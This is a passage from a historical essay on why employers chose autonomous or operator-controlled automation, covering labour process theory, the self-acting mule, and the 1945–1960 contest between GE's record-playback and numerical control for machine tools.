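# What historically decided between autonomous and operator-controlled automation

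## Background: who decides, the machine or the operator, and why an employer might care

Automation is the use of machines or programs to do work that people did before. The operator is the person who runs a machine or process and can change what it does while it runs. In autonomous automation, the machine or a program written elsewhere makes the working decisions, and the operator at most watches. In operator-controlled automation, the machine carries out decisions that the operator makes, records or can readily change. Employers have chosen between these two broad forms in machine shops, refineries, chemical plants, telephone exchanges and offices, and they face a similar choice today between AI systems that act on their own and AI tools that an employee directs. Historians disagree about whether the older cases were decided by cost, managers' wish to direct the work, or employers' wish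 to weaken their workers' bargaining power.

An employer that automates a task must still decide who plans the work, who sets its pace, who handles exceptions (cases the program or procedure did not foresee), and who, if anyone, has an override (a control for changing or stopping what the machine is doing). The employer can give all, some or none of these roles to the person at the machine. In the early 1980s the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, visited manufacturers that were leading users of computer-controlled equipment. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984) concluded that nothing inherent in the technology required any one way of organising work.

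### One job on a lathe

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. Suppose a shop has an order for a hundred steel shafts that step down from 40 millimetres in diameter to 30. On a hand-operated lathe, a machinist reads the drawing and decides how fast to spin the bar, how fast to feed the tool along it and how much metal to remove at each pass. The machinist slows down if the tool starts to chatter and takes thinner cuts if the steel is harder than usual.

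In an operator-controlled version of the automated job, the machinist cuts the first shaft by hand while the machine records the motions, or enters the dimensions at a control on the machine. The lathe then cuts the other ninety-nine. The machinist plans the cuts, can slow the feed or change a step, and deals with the hard bar when it turns up.

In the autonomous version a programmer in an office works out every cut from the drawing and sends down coded instructions. The operator clamps the bar, presses start and takes off the finished shaft. Speeds and feeds come from the office, and the operator's only override may be an emergency stop. When the hard bar arrives, the lathe goes on cutting at the programmed rate until the tool breaks, or until the operator stops it and fetches somebody. (Recording the machinist's motions is the idea behind record-playback, and office-written code the idea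 behind early numerical control, two methods that American engineers developed after 1945.)

Both shops make the same shaft, but they differ in where the knowledge of how to make it ends up. An employer can have several reasons to care about that.

### Three motives

The economic motive for choosing a design is to lower the cost or raise the value of output. If the cuts are already planned, for example, a shop might put a lower-paid operator on the lathe or have one operator mind three lathes.

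The managerial motive for choosing a design is that it lets managers plan, standardise and measure work. If every shaft takes eleven minutes, managers can promise a delivery date, order the same shaft from two plants and see which is behind.

An employer has a labour-control motive when it chooses a design to reduce workers' power over pace, pay or staffing. A machinist who alone knows how to make a shaft can hold back output or strike with some effect, because he is harder to replace than someone who loads bars into an automatic machine.

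These are distinct in principle but overlap in practice because of what an employer buys. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) reviews labour process theory, a Marxist tradition that studies how employers turn hired time into finished work. The theory starts from the premise that employers pay for a worker's capacity to work for some hours, but production requires actual effort, and employers can't be sure how much they will get. They therefore supervise. According to Qin and Cheon, the economists Andrew Friedman and Richard Edwards traced this need for control to the pursuit of profit and saw no need to assume that employers wanted to dominate workers for its own sake.

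When a manager moves the planning of cuts into the office to get twelve shafts a shift from a machinist who had settled on nine, the change weakens the machinist's control over the pace of work and also raises output per wage. The accounts will show only the twelve shafts. A time standard also serves both purposes, since the figure that helps a planner schedule an order helps a foreman discipline a slow worker. So a memorandum in which managers say they want control does not prove that they gave up money to get it, and a healthy profit does not prove that the design was technically better.

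### Braverman and the cheapening of skill

Harry Braverman gave the best-known account of automation as an instrument of control in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He focused on deskilling, the redesign of work so that it needs less skill and judgement from the worker. In his account, the central step is to separate conception from execution, so that managers take over the planning and leave workers to carry out narrow pieces of the work. His model was the scientific management of Frederick W. Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements, broke jobs into small steps and prescribed a single best method for each. The office-programmed lathe closely fits this description because the programmer plans the work and the operator carries it out.

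A much older argument for the same redesign is that it cuts labour costs. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician, pointed out in 1832 that a worker who makes a whole article must have enough skill for the hardest step, so the employer pays for that skill during the easy steps too. An employer who divides the job can buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. Tinel (2013), in *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour?*, gives Braverman most of the credit for rediscovering this "Babbage principle".

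Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, quotes an eighteenth-century case from Birmingham. A man stamping metal buttons earned 14 to 18 pence a day. A child paid a penny or two put each button in place and took it away afterwards, and the man stamped at least twice as many. The shop got two men's output for little more than one man's wage, which could explain the arrangement even if the employer had no wish to weaken the man's bargaining power. Berg also warns against taking the child's wage as a measure of the child's skill, since employers in many trades sought out children's quick fingers but did not pay for them. This makes it hard to detect deskilling from pay records alone.

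According to Qin and Cheon, critics mainly faulted Braverman for romanticising craft work and for leaving workers almost no role except to submit. Friedman's correction matters most for the choice between kinds of automation. Besides direct control, he identified a strategy of "responsible autonomy", in which managers leave workers some discretion so that they will use it for the firm's benefit. Managers do this because workers resist close control and because coercion can get only limited effort from them. On this view, an employer may give machinists the program editor for commercial reasons, so operator-controlled automation need not be a concession won by labour. Deskilling becomes one policy among several, and finding out how often employers chose it requires surveys of actual workshops.

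### Marglin, Landes and the factory

In *What Do Bosses Do? The Origins and Functions of Hierarchy in Capitalist Production* (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin applied this question to the first factories. Before them, many British textile workers spun and wove at home under the putting-out system. A merchant supplied wool or cotton, which he continued to own, and paid the household for the yarn or cloth it returned. The household decided when and how hard to work. Marglin proposed that employers gathered workers into factories to control their hours and effort, and that this was profitable even where the technique stayed the same. Most economic historians instead explained the factory by its machinery, which needed water or steam power and so drew workers to one place.

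Marglin's best evidence comes from trades in which the technology stayed the same. Woollen spinners used the spinning jenny, a hand-worked machine with several spindles, in both cottages and factories until well into the nineteenth century. Benjamin Gott, a large Yorkshire manufacturer, never used power in his spinning or weaving rooms in some twenty-five years as a factory master, and he seems to have made a satisfactory profit. In Marglin's account, supervision was worth paying for because home workers took part of the gain as leisure when rates rose, and because they had control of the merchant's material. Some wetted the wool to make it heavier or secretly sold a little of it.

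The argument depends on what counts as efficiency. Suppose a weaver makes ten yards of cloth in ten hours at home, and fourteen yards in fourteen hours in the master's shed. The master is better off because he earns a margin on each yard, but output per hour has not changed. According to Marglin, costs generally fell without any improvement in technique, because discipline brought more output from more labour and the end of pilfering only moved income from workers to employers.

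David Landes, one of the historians Marglin had criticised, replied in 1986 with "What Do Bosses Really Do?". By Berg's account, Landes granted that employers wanted control over work but denied that this was enough to make factories succeed. He argued that putting-out was so cheap that a workshop without powered machines could not compete with it, and that factories won when they had such machines. He thought the machines were so much more productive than hand labour that mills could have paid more for their workers and still made money.

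The evidence does not favour either Marglin or Landes in every trade. Marglin cites the judgement that by 1803 the clothiers had almost completed the move of wool spinning on to their own premises, with the same jenny, which is hard to reconcile with Landes's view. But a note to Marglin's essay gives figures for handlooms in 1840 that point the other way. At Norwich only 656 of 3,398 handlooms stood in factories. In the Coventry ribbon district 545 did, while capitalists employed another 1,264 outside. The historian who supplied these figures gave no source. If they are roughly right, supervised workshops without power could survive in weaving but had not displaced cottage weaving, even after decades.

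Berg criticizes Landes for treating technology as if it had its own momentum, and Marglin for focusing so closely on the factory that he takes the machine for granted. Richard Arkwright's water frame, the 1769 spinning machine usually given as the reason for the first cotton mills, shows what they missed. A small version turned by hand spins well, and households could have used it at home. But Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. The historian Berg quotes suspects that Arkwright feared cottagers would copy the machine in private and ruin his patent. If so, the machine required a factory because of how its owners licensed it, and the control they wanted was over their royalties rather than over labour.

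Tinel also objects to Marglin's claim that merchants split up the work to keep each worker ignorant of the whole. Craft workers knew how to make the whole article at first and lost that knowledge only after the division of labour, so ignorance cannot have put them in the merchant's power. Tinel argues that they depended on the merchant because they had no other way to live. Similarly, a machinist has some leverage from knowing how to cut the shaft, but still depends on the employer, who owns the lathe.

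### A rule for reading the cases

A small piece of arithmetic helps to show what it would take to establish a motive. It is an expository device, and there is no suggestion that managers worked it out in this form. Compare the autonomous lathe with the operator-controlled one, and count everything per part. Autonomy pays if

w + m > k + F/n + pL

Here w is the operator wages saved, and m is the value the employer puts on control, either for its own sake or for benefits the other terms leave out. On the cost side, k is the extra capital cost, F is the cost of writing the program, n is the number of parts in the batch, p is the probability of a failure that an operator in charge would have prevented, and L is the loss from such a failure.

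In an invented example, autonomy saves $15 of wages per part and adds $6 of capital cost. The program costs $400, or $4 a part for a batch of 100. One part in a hundred goes wrong at a loss of $300, so the expected failure loss is $3 a part. The total cost is 6 + 4 + 3 = $13 a part, which is less than the $15 saved. Autonomy therefore pays even with m at zero, and the purchase can be explained without power.

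For a batch of 25, the program costs $16 a part and the total is $25, so autonomy loses $10 on every shaft unless something else makes up the difference. The two methods cost the same at about 67 parts. Real shops fall on both sides of a break-even point like this. Among the seven small metalworking firms that OTA studied, two had typical lots of 50, two had lots of about 100, and three had lots of 250 or more. With these invented costs, the shops with lots of 50 would lose $2 a part by choosing autonomy. A shop that makes the same 25 shafts four times writes the program only once, so its n is 100.

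Suppose a firm with batches of 25 buys the autonomous lathe anyway. It may value control at $10 a part or more, or it may have misjudged the programming cost. A manager who expected the program to cost $100 would have calculated a total of $13 a part and bought the lathe in good faith. The remaining possibility is a subsidy, such as a customer paying for the programming, which would lower the firm's own cost to $9 a part.

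Estimates from the time of purchase show what managers expected, and the contracts show who paid, but the firm's later behavior is stronger evidence of its motive. A firm that had merely misjudged the cost of programming should change course once it sees the actual cost, or at least stop buying more such machines. A firm that depended on a subsidy should lose interest when the subsidy ends. A firm that wanted control should continue and accept the loss.

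Even a large m does not show which kind of control the firm wanted. If the motive was labour control, purchases should be concentrated where machinists were well organised or had recently been on strike, and managers should stop operators from editing the program even when a quick change at the machine would prevent scrap. If the motive was managerial, purchases should be just as common in plants without a union, and managers should use the measurements they paid for.

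It is also easy to overestimate m. If control over pace brings three more shafts a shift, the gain from those shafts is ordinary profit and belongs in the sum as money. A historian who leaves it out will find a large unexplained m and may attribute it to a love of power.

### The self-acting mule

Cotton spinning is an early test case. The spinning mule carried several hundred spindles on a wheeled carriage. As the carriage ran out from the frame, it drew and twisted the yarn, and as it ran back, it wound the yarn on to the spindles. By the 1790s water power could drive part of this cycle, but the winding still depended on the spinner, who pushed the carriage back while adjusting the spindle speed with one hand and a guide wire with the other, so that the yarn built up into a firm, even package. This took long practice, so spinners were expensive and hard to replace. In 1825 Richard Roberts,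 a Manchester engineer, patented a "self-acting" mule, and by 1830 he had a version that did the winding too.

Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist whom Marglin calls the leading apologist for the factory system, welcomed Roberts's new machine in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835). Ure wrote that mill owners had turned to Roberts because of spinners' strikes, and that the machine would bring the spinners to order. So a supporter of the employers openly named labour control as a motive. Similarly, in a passage that Marglin quotes, Ure wrote that Arkwright's great achievement was to devise and enforce a code of factory discipline.

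Spinners kept working in the mills after the self-actor was introduced. Mills converted to it gradually from the mid-1830s, and hand mules lasted for decades more on fine yarn. In a 1979 article on the self-acting mule, the economic historian William Lazonick found that the men who ran the new machines, called minders, still led small teams and kept their standing as skilled workers. He attributed this mainly to how mills organised work. Each minder recruited assistants called piecers, who joined broken threads, and pushed them to work hard. He paid them a fixed wage out of his own piece-rate earnings, so he had a strong reason to keep them busy, and the mill owner spent less on foremen. Lancashire also had many competing firms, and an owner who confronted the minders risked a stoppage while his competitors kept producing. Later the minders' unions grew strong enough to defend the arrangement.

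The supervisory reason must account for the early decades, because spinners' unions rarely lasted long before about 1850. The self-actor was also less automatic than its name suggested. Threads still broke, and minders had to keep adjusting the winding as the package of yarn grew. The machine had taken over the movement that made the old spinner hard to replace, but people still had to handle the exceptions, and someone had to supervise those people. A mill owner who paid extra for a self-actor in 1835 because of Ure's promise did want more control over labour, but he overestimated how much the machine would give him.

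## Machine tools, 1945–1960: recording the machinist or programming the machine

Record-playback and numerical control (N/C) both let a shop quickly switch an automated lathe or milling machine from making one part to making another. Record-playback repeated the motions of a machinist, or of a stylus following a pattern, while N/C followed coded numbers that a programmer had worked out from a drawing of the part. General Electric demonstrated record-playback in 1947, five years before the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed its N/C machine to industry. By the mid-1960s N/C had become the standard method, and record-playback survived mainly in robots.

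The historian David Noble gave the best-known explanation in *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984). He argued that record-playback lost because it relied on the skill and cooperation of machinists, and the managers, engineers and Air Force officers who chose between the methods wanted to do without both. He used company papers and laboratory files from the time, but much of his evidence about motives comes from engineers recalling events decades later. The Air Force's own files on the N/C project no longer existed when he began his research.

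### How record-playback worked

GE's system handled each axis (direction of tool movement) separately. The motor that drove an axis also turned a selsyn, a small rotating generator whose output voltage shifts in phase as its shaft turns. Gears linked the two so that 0.075 inch of tool travel turned the selsyn once and shifted the phase by 360 degrees, or 4.8 degrees per thousandth of an inch. While a machinist cut the first part, a recorder put each selsyn's signal on its own track of a magnetic tape, with a steady reference signal beside them.

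On playback, the tape supplied the phase that each selsyn should have at that moment. A circuit compared it with the selsyn's actual phase, and an amplifier drove the motor until the two agreed. Engineers call a system that uses a motor to correct a measured error a servomechanism, or servo. The tape could also switch the spindle and the coolant pump on and off. Because the control read position from the phase rather than from the tape's length, a tape that had stretched in a humid shop still gave an accurate part.

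For a curved part, the machinist could run a stylus along a template while the tape recorded the stylus's path, so record-playback needed the template only once. The tracer machines that many shops already had needed it for every part, because their cutters copied the stylus's movement directly.

The recording method could only reproduce cuts that a machinist or template had already made. Because the tape held only positions, the lathe would feed the tool just as fast if a later bar was harder, as would a lathe programmed in an office. Noble faults the designers of both methods for assuming that nobody would need to step in once the tape existed.

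Record-playback gave control to the machinist who made the tape, and much less to whoever ran it afterwards. Harry Palmer, a manager on the GE project, called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because one expert would record and lower-paid operators would load bars into several machines. All its promoters ranked this saving of skill as its first advantage. But every new part needed a new recording, so a shop would always need some skilled machinists, and their union could claim the programming as its members' work. There is a little evidence that this would have happened. Erik Christenson, who studied automatic machines in Britain for the Trades Union Congress in 1968, came across six record-playback boring machines. On these, and on other machines that workers programmed by hand, machinists had kept control of the job and their old rate of pay.

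### How numerical control worked

With N/C, the programmer works out the cutter's path from the drawing, and nobody cuts a first part by hand. To cut a disc with a radius of 4 inches using a milling cutter with a radius of half an inch, the programmer has to describe the path of the cutter's centre, a circle of radius 4.5 inches. MIT's control could follow only straight lines, so the programmer replaces the circle with short chords. A chord of length c deviates from a circle of radius R by about c²/(8R). To keep this error within a thousandth of an inch, the programmer can make c at most √(8 × 4.5 × 0.001), or about 0.19 inch, so the circle needs about 150 chords. For each chord, the programmer works out the distance along each axis and the time the cut should take, converts the figures into binary code and punches them into a paper tape.

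An oscillator in the control generated a steady stream of pulses, each representing 0.0005 inch of travel. If the cutter had to move 0.16 inch along one axis and 0.10 inch along the other to follow a chord, the control sent 320 pulses to the first motor and 200 to the second, and spread both sets over the same time so that the cutter travelled in a straight line. A decoder turned the pulses into a voltage for the servo. A measuring device on each axis sent back pulses for the distance covered, and the control corrected any difference from the commanded distance.

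The tape gave each point as a distance from the previous one. Jay Forrester, who was building MIT's Whirlwind computer, had proposed this after telling the engineers that a control able to store every position outright would have to be larger than Whirlwind. As a result, the operator often had to rerun the whole program after an interruption.

Numerical control (N/C) could cut shapes that existed only as equations and coordinate more axes than a person could steer. Its great weakness was programming, which took weeks by hand for a complex part. The programmer had to foresee every movement, and mistakes showed up only when the tape ran on the machine. A machinist making a record-playback tape could see and correct mistakes while cutting the first part. Noble compares N/C to the Jacquard loom, whose cards workers punched from a pattern on squared paper, and record-playback to the player-piano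 rolls that captured a pianist's performance.

### General Electric in Schenectady

GE began its project just after it lost a strike. In January 1946 the United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers, many of whose leaders were former machinists, shut all the company's American plants. In Schenectady, New York, where GE had its headquarters, fifteen thousand union members gathered at the gates, office workers joined them, and local clergymen and businessmen signed a newspaper advertisement urging the company to settle. GE settled in March for a raise of eighteen and a half cents an hour.

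Later that year Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers in GE's Industrial Control Division, started work on a programmable machine tool. Holmes had been reading "Machines Without Men", a *Fortune* article about automatic factories. They first recorded the turns of a motor on steel wire, but the wire could carry only one channel, so they switched to magnetic tape, which could carry four. When they demonstrated the system in 1947, it reproduced recorded motions to a thousandth of an inch, as accurately as any tracer machine then on the market.

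Noble attributes GE management's strong interest in automation to the strike and the shop-floor disputes that followed. He infers this from the setting, and the inference is plausible because three hundred workers in the same Industrial Control Division walked out over a speed-up in August 1950. But the machine GE paid for after the strike was record-playback. A wish to depend less on machinists can explain why GE wanted automation, but it does little to explain why the company later preferred another kind.

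GE did not treat record-playback as something its machinists might welcome. Its engineers did all the cutting for the tapes themselves, and Holmes recalled that nobody told the union about the project. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut, then a GE publicist, remembered that the people who showed him an automated milling machine wanted no publicity, because they expected the union to frighten its members about losing their jobs. He used the idea in *Player Piano* (1952), in which engineers record the best machinist in the shop and then no longer need him.

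### The Air Force and MIT

Numerical control (N/C) grew out of a measuring problem. John Parsons made helicopter rotor blades in Traverse City, Michigan, and needed accurate templates to check their curved shape. His toolroom workers calculated 17 points on a curve, drew a line through them and filed the metal to fit. In the late 1940s Parsons had his chief engineer, Frank Stulen, use IBM accounting equipment to calculate 200 points, and a machinist drilled a hole at each one. The tolerance fell from 0.009 inch to 0.001. Parsons then reasoned that if punched cards could produce the list of numbers, they could also position the drill, which would eliminate both the operator and the operator's errors. Stulen recalled that even the hand-drilled version let the firm hire cheaper labour. But the plant had no union until the United Auto Workers organised it in 1950, so N/C can hardly have begun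 as a way to weaken one.

In June 1949 the Air Force gave Parsons a $200,000 contract for an automatic machine to mill wing sections for new jet aircraft. He hired MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory to supply the controls. Parsons planned a series of straight cuts at calculated depths, which would leave small ridges for someone to file off. The MIT engineers wanted a cutter that could move along three axes at once and follow any mathematically defined surface. Within weeks Gordon Brown, the laboratory's head, wrote to a colleague that the job was a "wonderful opportunity" to carry forward the thesis research of two graduate students. Parsons protested that the new design went far beyond his contract. His company ran short of money, and the Air Force let MIT take over the project.

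This is the best evidence about motive from the MIT side, because Brown wrote it at the time and to an insider. It concerns research and funding and does not mention machinists. J. Francis Reintjes, who ran the laboratory in the mid-1950s and later published his own history, *Numerical Control* (1991), gave a compatible account of the years after the machine worked. According to Noble, Reintjes thought the academics' work should have ended once they had proved the method feasible. Noble lists several reasons they continued: the project paid a good part of the laboratory's bills, some of the staff had business interests in N/C, it brought MIT favourable attention, and they believed they were starting a revolution in manufacturing. The engineers undervalued the machinist's skill, expecting to put it on tape with little trouble. That mistake made them careless about what programming would cost,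 but it does not show that they set out to take power from anyone.

In about 1950, Lockheed surveyed thirteen aircraft firms, which were supposed to benefit from numerical control (N/C). The firms wanted a large tracer machine that worked from templates, and none showed interest in N/C. MIT demonstrated its machine in September 1952 to 215 people from 130 companies. Jack Rosenberg, who designed a later N/C system, recalled that the work did not persuade any aerospace company to risk its own money.

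MIT's cost figures help to explain why. In 1954 two MIT economists, Robert Gregory and Thomas Atwater, compared the laboratory's costs for a set of parts with estimates from New England machine shops. George Newton, a senior member of the laboratory, read their findings in the spring of 1955 and wrote back that the vast majority of the jobs had cost more with N/C. He worried that readers would see the report's caveats as a way to avoid concluding that N/C was uneconomic. In the published version, Gregory and Atwater still called N/C competitive with conventional methods, though they admitted that programming was expensive.

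The Air Force then created the market for numerical control (N/C). By the end of 1955 it had changed the specifications on $100 million worth of machine orders from tracer control to N/C, and it bought more than a hundred N/C machines for aircraft builders to use at government expense. It also paid MIT to develop APT, a programming language for machines with up to five axes. Douglas Ross, who led that work, admitted that he and his colleagues had known nothing about machining when they began.

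### Why GE dropped record-playback

Some visitors to GE's demonstrations objected that its system was not accurate enough. Every servo lags or overshoots a little, and GE used servos both to record and to play back. If each could be off by 0.0005 inch, the combined error could reach 0.001 inch, and the tape also recorded any flaw in the template. Harry Ankeney, of the machine builder Giddings and Lewis, recalled that aircraft customers had a "mania for accuracy" and would reject without a trial any system with a known loss of accuracy. The defect was real but small. GE was reproducing motions to within 0.001 inch, while the Air Force's 1949 contract with Parsons specified 0.003 inch, though for a much larger machine.

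A stronger technical objection is that the Air Force was starting to want five-axis machines, which move the cutter in three directions while tilting it and turning the work. No machinist can steer five motions together, so nobody could have made the recording. The Air Force needed calculated tapes for this work, which is enough to explain its choice without a conflict with machinists. The objection applies much less to ordinary shops. David Gossard, an engineer who tried to revive programming by demonstration in the late 1960s, estimated that 80 percent of N/C work outside aerospace needed only curves in two directions with simple changes of depth in the third. And the N/C machine that MIT demonstrated in 1952 had only three axes.

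GE had also left the system unfinished. The engineers had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronization. They could not yet record slowly and play back fast, and they could not convince visitors that one tape would run several machines or that a shop could erase mistakes. Holmes said he had ideas for most of this but had already spent "a bundle of money", and that GE moved him to other work around 1950, probably to stop him spending more. A larger budget might well have solved these problems. Some visitors thought the machine's 200 or so electronic tubes made it too complicated for a workshop, but that cannot be why N/C won, since MIT's machine used 250 tubes and 175 relays.

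Noble passes quickly over a commercial objection that probably deserves more weight. Several manufacturers pointed out that if they needed a template to make the tape, they could use the same template to make the parts. GE answered that the template could now be cheap and disposable, that it would not need storing, and that the tape would eventually run faster than a tracer, though it did not yet. For curved parts, then, the owner of a tracer machine would save only a modest amount by buying a roomful of untried electronics. A shop turning plain stepped shafts needed no template and had more to gain, but such shops seldom heard of the system. GE sold controls only to machine-tool builders, to avoid competing with its own customers. Palmer thought users would have wanted the system, but he recalled that builders resisted anything that made their existing designs obsolete.

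Palmer also remembered that GE stopped pushing record-playback after 1949, when it accepted an N/C order worth several million dollars. The date is hard to believe, because the Air Force had only just signed its first contract for an N/C machine in 1949, and the large orders came after 1954. John Dutcher of GE was also still describing the merits of record-playback in a joint paper with Ankeney in October 1954. Palmer may have combined two events that happened several years apart. He was probably right about the cause, because once the Air Force was paying for N/C, GE had an assured customer for it and almost none for record-playback.

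Noble's case relies most on what people at GE told him about control. Holmes, Dutcher and a marketing manager remembered a machine builder's engineer saying, "Do what I say, not what I do." He wanted a machine that took instructions from managers instead of copying workers. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, said that N/C gave management control and asked why management shouldn't have it. Dutcher had already designed an automatic grinding machine for Bethlehem Steel, which complained that its operators would finish only eight rolls a day no matter what.

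These statements are frank and consistent, but they come from interviews long after the event, when everyone knew which method had won and the quarrel over automation and skill had become familiar. Documents from the time give a different account. John Diebold of the Harvard Business School, who wrote an early study of automation, called record-playback "a very good solution" for small batches, but thought that copying hand motions was a poor use of the new control technology. He wanted engineers to design wholly new machines. His objection to record-playback came from an enthusiast's impatience with half-measures and made no reference to unions.

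One written assessment from the period shows that managers wanted control. The Specialmatic, a lathe control of the late 1950s, let the operator build up a program at the machine from ready-made steel keys and set the speeds with dials. L. A. Leifer, an engineer at the Gisholt Machine Tool Company, listed this among its faults, because "the system does not contribute to close production control by management." He added that some users cared most about holding each job to the planning department's speeds, which operating staff could then do little to change. Such control over production would serve equally well to control labour. Gisholt nevertheless used the Specialmatic for a time before Giddings and Lewis bought the company.

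### When managers gave up a cheaper method

A later episode at Ford is better evidence for Noble than anything at GE, because Ford's managers had seen what each way of programming cost. Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in the company's Dearborn tool and die shop, thought Ford's computer programming language was slow and left expensive N/C machines idle. In the late 1960s he spent a few hours teaching two machinists to write tapes for straight cuts with a desk calculator and a tape punch. On three typical parts, their method cost a fifth as much as the programming office's and took a quarter of the time. The shop's machinists programmed all such work for a year and a half. As contract negotiations approached, the United Auto Workers insisted that its members keep the programming. Ford refused, and Kuhn's superiors ordered him to go back to the office's method.

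Ford kept paying for office programming after it knew a cheaper way existed, and it changed course when the union claimed the work. Under the rule for reading the cases, that points to labour control. The figures and the explanation come from Kuhn, who was a partisan of his own method, so the case would be stronger if we also had Ford's account. The case also counts against one part of Noble's argument. Kuhn's machinists were writing numerical tapes, so N/C did not by itself take programming away from the shop floor; Ford's managers did, by deciding who could write the program.

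The first industrial robot, the Unimate, did use recording. An operator guided its arm through a job such as spot welding, and the machine repeated the recorded motions. Joseph Engelberger, whose firm built it, asked MIT engineers about numerical control in 1959 but found it too expensive. He recalled that managers often objected to letting workers teach the robot, because the workers might teach it to work slowly. General Motors still bought the first Unimate in 1961. It had reason to distrust its workforce after a long strike of its own in 1945–46, but it accepted recording where that was clearly the cheaper and more practical method.

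### The argument over Noble's book

Reviewers disagreed about how much of this Noble had proved. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, the historian Merritt Roe Smith praised the research but complained that Noble neglected basic chronology and disregarded economic explanations. The uncertain date of GE's N/C order suggests that the complaint about chronology was fair. David Brody, a historian of labour in the steel industry, attacked the book in *Science* as dogmatic and pointed to a gap between what the military wanted and what corporate industry wanted. That gap is important here because an aircraft programme that needs five axes has little reason to want the same machine as a job shop that needs a hundred brackets.

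James Fallows, reviewing the book in 1984, admired Noble's history of how N/C arrived but was far less persuaded by the implication that automation almost inevitably oppresses and deskills workers. B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die firm in Ann Arbor, Michigan, responded to the review in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that small job shops had adopted N/C because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, whereas larger batches could justify a special-purpose machine and skilled handwork was still economical for smaller ones. He had never seen a shop switch to N/C successfully without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought the machinist gained skill by planning the cuts as well as making them.

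Kuttner's range of batch sizes is consistent with the cost of programming, but his claim that about 90 percent of N/C machines stood in job shops is much less secure. Fallows replied with a 1983 survey by the trade journal *American Machinist*, in which plants with more than a hundred employees held 60 percent of the N/C equipment, the same as their share of all machine tools. A job shop can be part of a large factory, but Kuttner meant firms with fewer than fifty people.

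Even if Kuttner had been right about the numbers, he was describing 1980s machines, after prices had fallen. His letter is good evidence that N/C had economic uses and did not have to deskill the machinist. It doesn't show why the Air Force and the machine builders chose N/C in the 1950s, when few small shops could have bought it. Noble can therefore be largely right about who paid for N/C in that decade and still overstate what the technology required of workers.

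### Britain, and the state as buyer

British firms tried to sell N/C at about the same time. *Continuous Path* (Hamilton, 1997) describes four projects from the mid-1950s, three at the electronics companies Ferranti, Electrical and Musical Industries (EMI) and British Thomson-Houston, and one at the traditional machine-tool maker Alfred Herbert. British Thomson-Houston got as far as a trial of its punched-card system at the British United Shoe Manufacturing Company. Newspapers and trade journals covered automation heavily, but the market the firms expected did not appear, and they gave up all four projects. Hamilton thinks the electronics firms misdirected what little marketing they could afford, but he mostly blames the established machine-tool makers for being too conservative to take up the new technology.

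Conservatism may have held back the British makers, but American buyers were also cautious when they had to spend their own money. In 1950 the Arma Corporation of Brooklyn, which made naval gunfire controls, demonstrated a lathe controlled by a punched paper roll. *Business Week* reported that it finished in four minutes a part that took a skilled machinist thirty, and that one operator without much skill could run up to four such lathes. Arma received hundreds of inquiries but no orders. Its president left, Navy work picked up with the Korean War, and the company dropped the project.

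These failures are hard to reconcile with the view that managers were eager to pay for power over machinists. Arma's lathe needed a less skilled operator and ran on a program from the office, which is much of what employers are supposed to have wanted, yet they did not buy it. Some of them surely liked the idea of more control, but in 1950 they did not value it enough to accept the price and risk of an untried machine.

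When the Air Force bought numerically controlled machines for aircraft companies in the mid-1950s, the companies did not have to find the capital, and they could gain from the machines even if their managers cared nothing for control. The purchases are therefore very weak evidence of what managers wanted from their workers, but they do show that the Air Force wanted complex shapes, machines with more axes, and programs that it could send quickly from one plant to another in an emergency.

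The American record is stronger evidence than the British that state buying made the difference, because the same American firms ignored N/C before the Air Force paid for it and adopted it afterwards. The British case does not prove this, because Britain's machine-tool industry differed from the American one in other ways and Hamilton himself explains the British failure without appealing to state buying.

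The Air Force also briefly backed the other method, recording a machinist's motions. Thomas Edwards, the civilian engineer who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force in 1951, wrote that recording would probably be much cheaper for machine tools, because MIT's machine needed 15,000 commands a minute, which someone had to calculate. He proposed a small "indicer", an office version of a milling machine on which an operator could make tapes without tying up production. With his support, Giddings and Lewis won a contract to build Lockheed a large milling machine for wing panels, using GE's record-playback controls. The Air Force paid for the system, the only complete one GE sold.

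William Pease, who directed the MIT project, complained to Brown that Edwards was judging N/C before anyone had properly studied how to prepare the tapes. Edwards soon left the Air Force. Joseph Columbro, his superior there, recalled thirty years later that senior officers felt they had already put too much into N/C to try something different. Meanwhile, an engineer from Giddings and Lewis who had seen the 1952 demonstration at MIT thought the electronics were far too elaborate for a machine shop. He decided to put them in a separate air-conditioned room, where they could calculate a magnetic tape from the drawing. The milling machine that the builders demonstrated in June 1955 kept GE's playback equipment and used the calculated tape to replace only the recording step, which had needed a machinist.

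## Numerical control on the shop floor, 1957–2000: what happened when operators were kept out or let in

The first N/C machines reached aircraft factories in 1957 and 1958. In 1959 they were idle about 80 percent of the time, according to Noble, partly because they broke down and partly because programmers could not write tapes fast enough to keep them busy. The shops were hot, dirty and full of electrical interference, and maintenance crews had no experience with electronic controls. When a machine failed, its builder and the electronics firm blamed each other.

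Mistakes on the tapes caused as much trouble as breakdowns. Edward Miller of Western Electric remarked that N/C "makes errors with greater authority than anything we are accustomed to." John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill at a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania, described two errors to his union's newspaper in 1967. One tape had 80 positions and skipped from the thirty-ninth to the forty-first. Glavin was supposed to return it to the programmer, which would have taken about two hours, but he put in the missing step himself. Another tape moved the table sideways while a two-inch drill was seven inches deep in the metal. The drill flew fifty feet down the shop and knocked off a helper's hat. Glavin then made sure he could read the tapes, though the company told operators they didn't have to.

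Bendix, which built some of the first controls, had expected exceptions of this kind and gave the operator a feed-rate override, a dial that scaled the speed at which the cutter moved through the metal. At 80 percent, a cut programmed to take 20 minutes takes 25, but the cutter still follows the programmed path. Murray Kanes, who helped design the Bendix machine, argued that an operator watching the cutter and the power meter could save tools and parts that a programmer's mistake would have ruined. He thought the reliability of the whole system would depend mainly on people.

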